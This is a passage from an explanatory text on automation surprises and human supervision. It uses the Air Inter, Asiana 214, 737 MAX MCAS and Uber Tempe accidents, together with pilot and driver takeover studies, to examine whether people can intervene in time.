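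At 145 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 850 feet a minute. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the normal rate for this approach as about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft settled at 3,300 feet a minute. The captain could not tell the two descents apart by counting clicks of the knob, because each click changed the setting by 0.1 degrees in one mode and by 100 feet a minute in the other, so 33 clicks from zero would produce either one.

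A single button changed the vertical mode and the lateral reference together. Vertical speed was paired with heading, and flight path angle with track, the same distinction between heading and track that put the ship on 090 off its line. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and flight path angle before the last turn towards the runway. On this flight, however, the controller was giving headings, and the investigators thought the captain might have delayed the switch to make them easier to follow. The captain would then have had to remember it later, while also correcting a poor line-up with the runway and preparing the aircraft for landing.

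The aircraft hit a mountain just under a minute after the descent began, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Had it descended at 800 feet a minute, it would still have been about 1,500 feet above the summit. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed indicator was amber, with its needle at the end of a scale that stopped at 2,000 feet a minute. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the airspeed was too high and extended the airbrakes, which addressed the speed but not the steep descent causing it. The pilots talked almost entirely about the lateral path, and neither tried to stop the descent.

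The investigators could not confirm that a mix-up between modes was to blame, and their report states that they could not establish the reason for the high rate of descent "with any degree of certainty". Fire had destroyed the main flight data recorder. A second recorder survived in part, but it had not stored what the crew selected on the panel or what the displays showed. The investigators inferred from the aircraft's movements that the autopilot was almost certainly in heading and vertical speed mode.

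That left open how the number got there. The investigators judged two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain believed the autopilot was in angle mode, after forgetting to switch modes or pressing the wrong button (an identical one was next to the knob). In the other, the captain knew it was in vertical speed mode but dialled the figure remembered from the briefing without thinking about its units. The investigators considered a fault in the control panel very improbable but could not rule it out. The US Federal Aviation Administration's later account, *Airbus A320-111*, describes the mode error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the investigators' wording.

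Rough frequencies support their ranking. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism, airlines had found a panel fault of the relevant kind in only one unit in some 1.4 million hours of A320 flying, or about once per million hours. Reported incidents suggested that crews misdirected a command, and failed to notice for some time, about once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times as often. Both figures rest on very few events, and the second also depends on pilots reporting their own mistakes.

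### Asiana 214

The Air Inter captain probably entered a number in one unit that the autopilot applied in another. In San Francisco on 6 July 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 lost an automatic function that they thought was still protecting them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), explains how this happened.

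The weather was clear, but the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode, which takes an aircraft to the altitude set in the selection window. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which caused the autothrottle to change to its hold mode, in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose and continued down with the engines at idle, and no automatic system would restore their power. None of the three pilots monitoring the approach noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

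Each step followed from the design, and the pilot had reversed the only plainly wrong result, the climb. The airspeed did not at first reveal the remaining problem. At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it was slowing quickly. The crew could also have noticed that the thrust levers were still at idle and that the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet and started to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

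Using two switches slightly differently might have prevented the crash. Flight directors are guidance symbols on the pilots' displays, and each pilot has a switch for them. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both switches off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew followed the practice loosely, and the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the NTSB found, the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and held 137 knots. A pilot who did not know the mode logic in detail would have had no reason to think the timing of these switches affected the engines.

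The investigators found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of airspeed in flight level change mode, what happens when a pilot overrides the autothrottle in that mode, and when the autothrottle engages by itself. The aircraft had a low-speed warning, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where a crew has plenty of height to recover.

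### How well pilots know the modes

Two accidents can't show whether these pilots were unusual. In the 1980s, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener (not Norbert Wiener) asked Boeing 757 pilots about their automation. Sarter and Woods report that about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

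To find out what surprised pilots, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. The low response rate makes the replies a poor guide to how common surprises are, since pilots who had been surprised had more reason to answer, but the descriptions are informative. The replies included 54 reports of trouble entering data, 38 of confusion about how the computer calculates and follows a vertical path, and 28 of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

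In one incident, the crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer, an old instruction they had stopped thinking about. When they reached the point where the automatic descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew worked out the problem and started the descent, but by then the aircraft was well above its calculated path. To return to that path, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute, which set off an alert in the control centre.

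In another group of reports, pilots entered a lower cruise speed on one page of the computer and assumed it would also apply to the descent. It did not, so the aircraft accelerated when they expected it to slow down.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, over 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered the basic procedures. In the later sessions, their errors and questions mostly concerned how the parts of the system worked together. For instance, a pilot could describe what the autothrottle did in a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

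For a more controlled test, the researchers built these trouble spots into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it individually. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours on highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot, and the researchers asked questions during the flight. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any one routine task, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but more than 14 showed gaps in each of seven less familiar tasks.

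One of the seven tests was aborting a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected, so the thrust levers would have advanced again. The other four said at once that they would disconnect it, but one of them did not know why. In another test, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode to follow a controller's instruction after the mode had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Only three could name all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. Eight pilots made a simpler mistake earlier in the approach by selecting the approach mode without first lowering the altitude set in the window. They were surprised when the aircraft stayed level at that altitude.

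The experimenters also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols then disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice. People are generally better at noticing when something appears than when something disappears. In the Air Inter case, if the captain forgot to change mode or the button did not work, the clue was also something missing, the mode change that should have appeared on the display.

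The experiment used a training simulator without motion and events the researchers expected to be hard, so its failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights. It does show that pilots can be competent in daily operation and still lack knowledge they would need in an emergency. Many of the pilots did not know they lacked it, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years without meeting a situation that would reveal the gap.

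Pilots of the more autonomous A320 have also reported surprises, and later work suggests that the gaps in pilots' knowledge persisted as automated cockpits became normal. Mauro and colleagues gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events, asked them for every explanation they could think of, and analysed 178 questionnaires. The captains averaged nearly 11,000 flying hours, mostly in automated aircraft. Each pilot saw three of the five events. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations of each event were all sound.

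| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots giving only sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway and turned back to it | It met the beam at too sharp an angle for the turn it could make | 83% |
| Climbed past a newly selected altitude | It was already capturing another one | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off when told to turn | The autopilot does not release the runway track until a certain height | 48% |
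| Ignored a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so it kept its last heading | 29% |
| Missed height limits on a programmed descent | The computer's path depended on position, height and speed in ways the crew could not see | 21% |

The pilots did best on the first event, which could happen in much the same way to someone flying by hand. They did worst on the two that depended on calculations inside the flight management computer. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who would do well. The test was somewhat unfair, because some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, and a pilot who can't explain an event on paper may still deal with it in the air.

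### Coping with a surprise

The recommended defence is to read the mode annunciations, the small labels that show which modes are active, after every selection. Many airlines also require pilots to call out changes so that the other pilot can check them. These steps are quick, but they require attention when the crew has least to spare. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism calculated that an A320 pilot could read a new mode label only by looking within about two degrees of it. A box appeared around the label for ten seconds and could attract the eye, but a pilot absorbed in the navigation display could miss it.

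Call-outs fail under the same pressure. According to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the Asiana pilot selected flight level change without announcing it, just before the other pilot set the flaps. A check also works only if the pilot knows what should appear. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, only five of the 20 pilots could name the two main autothrottle labels they should see during take-off.

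When confused, many pilots switch to a simpler mode. They abandon the programmed route and dial a heading, speed or altitude directly into the panel. Sarter and Woods found that pilots talked about the panel as if it were a separate system they could escape to, although to an engineer it is part of the same one. Experienced pilots used the panel selectively. To join a course soon after take-off, 93% of them used it, while 83% of the trainees preferred the computer, which required more typing while looking away from the instruments. At 29,000 feet, with time to spare, 79% of the experienced pilots reprogrammed the computer for an unexpected descent, while 83% of the trainees used the panel.

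The simpler mode causes difficulty later, when the crew wants to return to the programmed route. Pilots in the survey were often unsure whether re-engaging the automatic vertical path would put them back on it, or which of two sets of targets then applied. Pilots who rely on a few familiar modes also get less practice with the others. Two pilots who prefer different modes may find it harder to check each other's work.

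Experienced pilots prefer reprogramming at high altitude because it keeps the whole plan in one place, but at low altitude it can take up a pilot's attention for too long. During the survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and one version could reject an entry that another accepted, showing only the message "Invalid Entry". Pilots often had this problem while entering a new altitude limit during an approach, and some broke the limit as a result.

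Flying by hand removes the mode problem most completely. One crew in the survey was on final approach when a controller told them to stop descending and turn 90 degrees. They tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automation. The pilots then had to do everything themselves at low altitude, sometimes in busy airspace, without automation's precision or relief from fatigue. They also needed to be in practice at hand-flying. Asiana's policy encouraged full use of automation, and the NTSB thought that a pilot with more experience hand-flying the 777 would most likely have recognised the falling speed and added power.

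Hand flying removes the ambiguity only if the pilot controls both steering and speed. The Asiana pilot took over the steering but left the autothrottle connected in a mode that would not control speed. The crew had the workload of manual flight but still expected automatic speed control.

Whichever method they choose, pilots tend to correct the flight path without finding out what went wrong. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, had 12 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour simulation with difficult events and a colleague of the researchers as co-pilot. All of them got through it, in quite different ways. Poor feedback from the displays meant that they detected problems late, which made the problems worse. Few pilots tried to diagnose what had happened, partly because they lacked the knowledge and partly because they lacked time. Correcting the flight path first is sensible,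 but if the crew never goes back to find out what went wrong, they miss the last of Sheridan's five tasks, learning, and the same logic can surprise them again.

### Poor monitoring or poor feedback?

After Asiana 214, the airline and the investigators disagreed about how much the design was to blame. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed. It also argued, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would maintain a safe speed, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) noted that 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years.

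The NTSB listed the crew's actions, including inadequate monitoring of airspeed, under probable cause. It listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors. In ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*, Christopher Hart of the NTSB said that good piloting now includes watching for surprises from the automation, and that good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties".

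*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two schools of research on automation surprise. One compares what a pilot noticed and understood with what a competent pilot should have. The other treats the crew and the equipment as one system whose parts have to make sense of a situation together, and looks for what prevented them from doing so. Dekker favours the second. The accident in Dekker's talk involved mistaken mental models, older equipment and cultural factors. No training, manual or likely experience would have prepared the crew for what the automation did, so telling them to monitor more carefully would not have told them what to look for.

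There is still a serious case for holding individual pilots to a standard, because a pilot who watches height and speed can catch the effects of a mode error without identifying the error. The Air Inter pilots omitted many required call-outs, and there is no sign that they compared their height with the published minimum at nine miles from the beacon, when they were about 550 feet below it. That check required no understanding of modes and would have worked whatever the cause of the descent, including a broken panel. In San Francisco, an airspeed indicator showed the danger directly.

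No supervisor can watch everything all the time. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism argues that between one look at an instrument and the next, a pilot has to assume that the aircraft is behaving as expected. A pilot with no confidence in the automation would have to check every instrument continuously, which is impossible, and one with too much would hardly check at all. Every pilot settles somewhere in between, guided by a mental model of what the machine is doing. If the model is wrong, the pilot looks in the wrong places. The Air Inter captain saw that the airspeed was high and corrected it, apparently without asking why the aircraft would be gaining speed on a normal autopilot descent.

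Two studies suggest that the automation's design, rather than careless or weak pilots, is the main cause of these surprises, because pilots' difficulties depended more on which function they were using than on who was flying. In Mauro and colleagues' study, the share of sound explanations fell from 83% to 21% as the logic became more complicated and less visible, while experience made no measurable difference. Nearly all the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study were competent at the routine tasks, and nearly all had trouble with the same few others.

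Pilots still differ, however. About half of those in Mauro and colleagues' study understood the altitude-capture event and half did not, and nothing the researchers measured explained the difference. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a target, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. Practice evidently helps prevent such slips. The Air Inter pilots had just 162 and 61 hours on the A320, and their airline soon stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the type.

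The two explanations are connected, because poor feedback makes pilots worse at monitoring. A pilot who never sees why the aircraft levelled off early can't correct the belief that led to the surprise, and takes it into the next flight. Training can supply some of the missing knowledge. Mauro and colleagues doubt that manufacturers can make the automation much simpler, given the job it has to do. They object to courses that teach only procedures, since these leave a pilot unable to reason about an event the procedures don't cover. After the Air Inter crash, Airbus reduced one ambiguity by adding the two missing zeros, so that, according to the FAA, the window shows "-3300" for a descent that had once appeared as "-33".

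## Can a person at the controls intervene in time?

The extra zeros on the Airbus display make a wrong descent easier to notice. The crew still has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out, and the Air Inter pilots had less than a minute for all of it. An intervention succeeds only if the person at the controls can notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a response and act before the harm becomes unavoidable.

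Designers have to estimate both times, often years ahead. When they leave a hazard for a pilot or driver to handle, they assume that person will see it, understand it, know the remedy and be quick and strong enough to apply it. These expectations belong to K, the assumptions about the world in Zave and Jackson's formula. A specification can therefore depend on an assumption such as "the pilot will respond within three seconds", which the pilot may never have read.

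### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, makes the classic case that such assumptions are too generous. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones. Automation also removes the everyday work through which operators used to practise.

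Physical skill is the first to fade when operators stop using it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent years watching a machine instead of running it may have lost this fine timing and control it like a novice. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Since something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, Bainbridge argued that the operator needs to be "more rather than less skilled" than average.

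An operator's knowledge fades, and so does their awareness of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that awareness. An operator who must take over immediately has to make decisions with very little information.

Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the observer, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable.

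Bainbridge's remedies depend on the time available. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so its crew must practise responses in a realistic simulator until they are automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, the machine must respond automatically, and if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Training can't cover every fault, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow procedures and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the procedures don't cover the situation.

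The paper argues from a handful of earlier studies and does not measure how often takeovers fail. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that any of the usual remedies (training, procedures, design and further automation) can also enlarge the problem it was meant to reduce. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved all four remedies.

### What Boeing instructed MCAS to do

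The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. Boeing's tests and analysis indicated that the engines would probably make the controls lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules do not allow. Boeing's solution included new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The Indonesian safety committee (KNKT) explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash that MCAS also kept the handling close enough to the older model's that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

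MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with a thumb switch so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser.

MCAS was instructed, roughly, to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold. When the angle fell again, it was to move the stabiliser back. A pilot could stop the movement with the thumb switch, but MCAS would start again if the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

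The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. Two flight control computers alternated as master from flight to flight, and MCAS used only the sensor on the master's side. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS responded as it should when the nose is too high, even if the other sensor was giving the correct angle.

MCAS also had considerable control authority, or power over the vehicle's motion. The original design let it move the stabiliser 0.6° at a time. Flight tests showed that this was too little at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°, out of a possible 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Two uncorrected activations would therefore take the stabiliser to its stop. According to KNKT, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81° in three seconds, or 0.27° a second. At that rate, the original command would have ended after 2.2 seconds, but the larger one could run for more than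 nine.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column automatically cut off any nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction, therefore no longer stopped MCAS from trimming the nose down.

### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing based this on assumptions about pilots. The table compares those assumptions with what happened on the Lion Air flight that crashed and the one before it.

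| Step | What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Pilots would readily recognise the change in flight path and the turning trim wheel | Several alerts competed for attention, and a vibrating column may have drowned out the noise of the wheel |
| Diagnosing | Pilots would fall back on trained procedures, such as the one for a runaway stabiliser | A typical runaway is continuous, but this movement stopped and restarted, and the manuals did not describe MCAS |
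| Choosing | Pilots would trim until the column needed no force | Both crews pulled on the column first and did not consistently trim away the force |
| Acting | Pilots could control each activation with the column alone | After repeated activations the force exceeded 100 lb, against a regulatory limit of 75 lb for short periods |

Boeing also followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. In other guidance, on testing autopilots, three seconds is instead the shortest delay a safe design must tolerate. When a failure is tested in climb or cruise, recovery should not begin until at least three seconds after the pilot recognises it.

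The pilots met the three-second figure, in a sense. When MCAS first activated on the fatal Lion Air flight, the captain pulled the column back in under two seconds but didn't use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten. KNKT observes that the crews were reacting to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS, which they did not know existed. The three-second assumption was an imprecise instruction because it didn't specify which response it meant.

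Boeing's simulator tests could have exposed some of this, but they covered only the 0.6° movement at high speed, not the 2.5° movement at low speed, and did not reproduce the false sensor reading that would set off other alerts at the same time. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the crew would trim out each movement completely.

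The reasoning was circular. Boeing graded the hazard as only major because it assumed that pilots would cope. Under that grade, the rules did not require the detailed failure analyses that might have shown what pilots would have to cope with. The grade also made a single sensor acceptable, since a major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million.

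KNKT estimated the sensor's failure rate from one failure in about 500,000 hours of 737 MAX flying. With two sensors on each aircraft, that is one failure per million sensor-hours. This rate is acceptable for a failure whose effects are classed as "major" but ten times too high for one classed as "hazardous". The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single failure. Boeing's longer record for all 737s shows 25 false stall warnings around take-off in more than 240 million flight hours. That is close to one per 10 million flight hours, though the record includes only reported events. By either estimate the sensor was fairly reliable, and the greater error was believing that its failure would be easy to handle.

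### Two crews, one aircraft

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at lift-off, warning of an approaching stall. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that those on the left were wrong.

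Once the flaps were up, the nose kept dropping. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold, and a third pilot, travelling in the observer's seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. He later turned the power back on, saw the nose drop again, and switched it off for good. This test located the fault, although no one on board knew what MCAS was. The crew had needed 3 minutes 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to reach the solution.

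The next morning's crew had no third pilot. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer took more than a minute to find, and controllers kept giving them new headings. From 23:25:27, by the recorder's clock, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed it back up, usually to around 5 units or more on the trim scale. Trimming kept the aircraft flying but also reset MCAS, and the captain's attention was fully occupied.

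Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. In the next minute MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds in four bursts, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten seconds. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the pull on the first officer's column rose from 65 lb to 93 lb and later to 103 lb. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The first officer's training record included difficulty with manual flying, and a stronger pilot might have kept control longer. But the safety assessment had to hold for every pilot licensed to fly the aircraft, including one who took over in the middle of a problem that neither pilot understood. Bainbridge's point about lacking an up-to-date picture of the system applies especially strongly here, since the first officer had spent the previous minutes reading a checklist.

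### Why the procedure failed over Ethiopia

Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to respond. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an account on an aviation safety site, quotes the bulletin, which warned that the stabiliser could move in bursts of up to ten seconds and restart five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch. The bulletin told crews to use the cut-out switches. Pilots received these instructions in writing, not through formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

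On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went wrong just after take-off, reading up to 59° higher than the right one. MCAS first acted at 05:40:00. The crew used the cut-out switches about 38 seconds later, nearly six times as fast as the Lion Air crew who survived, but the plane crashed three minutes after that, killing all 157 people on board.

The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS moved it. The remaining way to bring the nose up was to turn a wheel beside the pilots' seats by hand. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes both pilots straining at the wheel about half a minute after the cut-out and saying it was not working.

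Speed was a large part of the reason. The engines had stayed at take-off power because the false sensor data also affected the automatic throttle. The crew had selected 238 knots, but the aircraft was flying at 332 when they cut out the trim. Aerodynamic force rises with the square of speed, so the load on a given surface at a given angle was almost double what it would have been at the selected speed. According to SKYbrary, the investigators thought that turning the wheel would have taken too much force and, in any case, too much time.

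After about two and a half minutes, with the speed above the aircraft's limit, the crew probably switched the electric trim back on. Aviation Safety Network infers this from sounds on the cockpit recording. The crew briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0. The nose dropped to 40° below the horizon, although the pilots were pulling back with up to 110 lb of force.

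The Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is American, agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but argued that the crew could have recovered by using more electric trim and less engine power. BEA (2023), the French investigation bureau, also accepted the findings on MCAS but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. It pointed out, for example, that the captain had repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot during a stall warning, contrary to procedure.

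The recorded figures give the NTSB's argument some support. Shortly before the cut-out, using the trim switch for nine seconds had raised the stabiliser from 0.4 units to 2.3. At that rate, about 11 more seconds would have returned it to the original 4.6, and MCAS could not have interrupted while the pilot held the switch. The pilots would then have had little need for the wheel.

But the crew had to know that those 11 seconds mattered more than cutting the power quickly, and the bulletin did not make the order of steps prominent. The procedure also depended on pilots being able to turn the wheel afterwards, which they could not do at this speed and trim. Boeing's correction to an incomplete instruction was therefore incomplete too. The crew noticed the problem, chose the prescribed remedy and applied it within 38 seconds, but it did not give them enough control authority to recover.

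### What certification changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, with new software that compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA also required simulator training and a working alert for when the sensors disagree.

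A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, it requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. This addresses a gap in the MAX's approval. KNKT found that Boeing had briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the larger MCAS movement without updating the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the larger movement.

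Of these changes, the limit on the machine's authority probably helps supervision most, because it protects the crew even when they have misdiagnosed the problem. Comparing sensors addresses one false assumption, but the crew has time to discover others if the pilot can always overpower the machine.

### One second in Tempe

On the road, the time available is usually much shorter. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

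- 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44 mph, the radar detected Herzberg and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next three seconds, the classification switched between "vehicle" and "other", and at 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle".
- At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around an unknown object.
- At 1.2 seconds it determined that a collision was imminent, and began a deliberate one-second delay.
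- At 0.2 seconds the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

The sensors had worked, but the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, so it did not predict that Herzberg would continue across the road. It also discarded her earlier movements each time it reclassified her, which made her path harder to predict. The car was about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 44 mph stops in about 28 m.

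Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no need. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for times when Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

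The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that a mobile phone was the distraction. An attentive driver would have had a fair chance of seeing Herzberg in time. But the design required the operator to pay continuous attention while the car handled nearly everything for long periods, which Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier.

### Touching the wheel and driving the car

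Researchers have since measured how quickly drivers can take over. In a typical experiment, a volunteer, often distracted by a game or a video, sits in a simulated car that drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to deliberately brake or steer.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated vehicle. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They responded later when they were holding a device or looking at another task.

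At 120 km/h, a car covers about 91 m in 2.72 seconds. This average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and a safe design has to allow for them. It is so short partly because of urgency. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) set no deadline for 26 drivers in a simulator, those with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. With a reading task, the median rose from about 4.6 seconds to 6.1.

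Drivers who retake control need time before they steer steadily. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, measured how well drivers kept their lane after the automation switched off. Their steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle, during which a car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre. They were steering throughout, and most of that distance would be uneventful on an empty motorway, but an emergency that calls for a precise swerve comes when their steering is least steady. A short takeover time can therefore hide a poor takeover, much as the Lion Air captain's two-second pull hid the lack of a diagnosis.

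International rules for Level 3 automated lane keeping normally give a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop itself. Drivers can easily touch the wheel in that time, but it is rather short for regaining steady control.

### Driver assistance that needs watching

Level 2 systems, which need constant supervision, are not guaranteed to give such notice, so the driver has to detect their mistakes unprompted. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, calls this being "on the loop", as opposed to in it (controlling the machine) or out of it (free to ignore the machine), and considers it the most difficult of the three positions. Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive with steering wheel sensors and cameras that detect wandering eyes or drooping eyelids.

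These measures check for signs of attention, but a driver can look at the road without following what the car is about to do. Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, would prefer machines that show their current state and next change, and indicate when something prevents that change. Until machines do this, Barshi recommends training and "proper paranoia", the habit of expecting a reliable machine to misbehave at any minute. A professional crew may sustain that for the length of an approach, but ordinary drivers would have to do it every day on the way to work, without an instructor or a second pilot.

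Tesla's systems have provided the largest public test. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had found many crashes in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked.

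Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets as well as motorways. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating the system in about 2.9 million cars, after reports that it had driven through red lights and into opposing lanes. Among other things, NHTSA was examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. If a car waits correctly at a red light and then suddenly moves off, the driver may have only a second or two to react, and the correct stop has just given them reason to think the car detected the light.

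### The rescues nobody counts

Defenders of human supervision reply, with good reason, that people often catch automated systems' mistakes and that accident files leave those cases out. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 mistakes a car makes, a collection of crash reports will contain only the hundredth, and a reader may conclude that drivers are useless.

Boeing records used by KNKT include some events missing from the accident files. Between 2001 and 2018, 737 crews reported 27 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack data. In 18 cases they chose to return, in three they diverted and in five they continued to their destination, with one outcome unknown. These crews coped with a shaking column and false instruments, but most were flying aircraft without MCAS, so the false reading did not also push the nose down. People seem to be good at rescuing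 a system when they have time and control authority.

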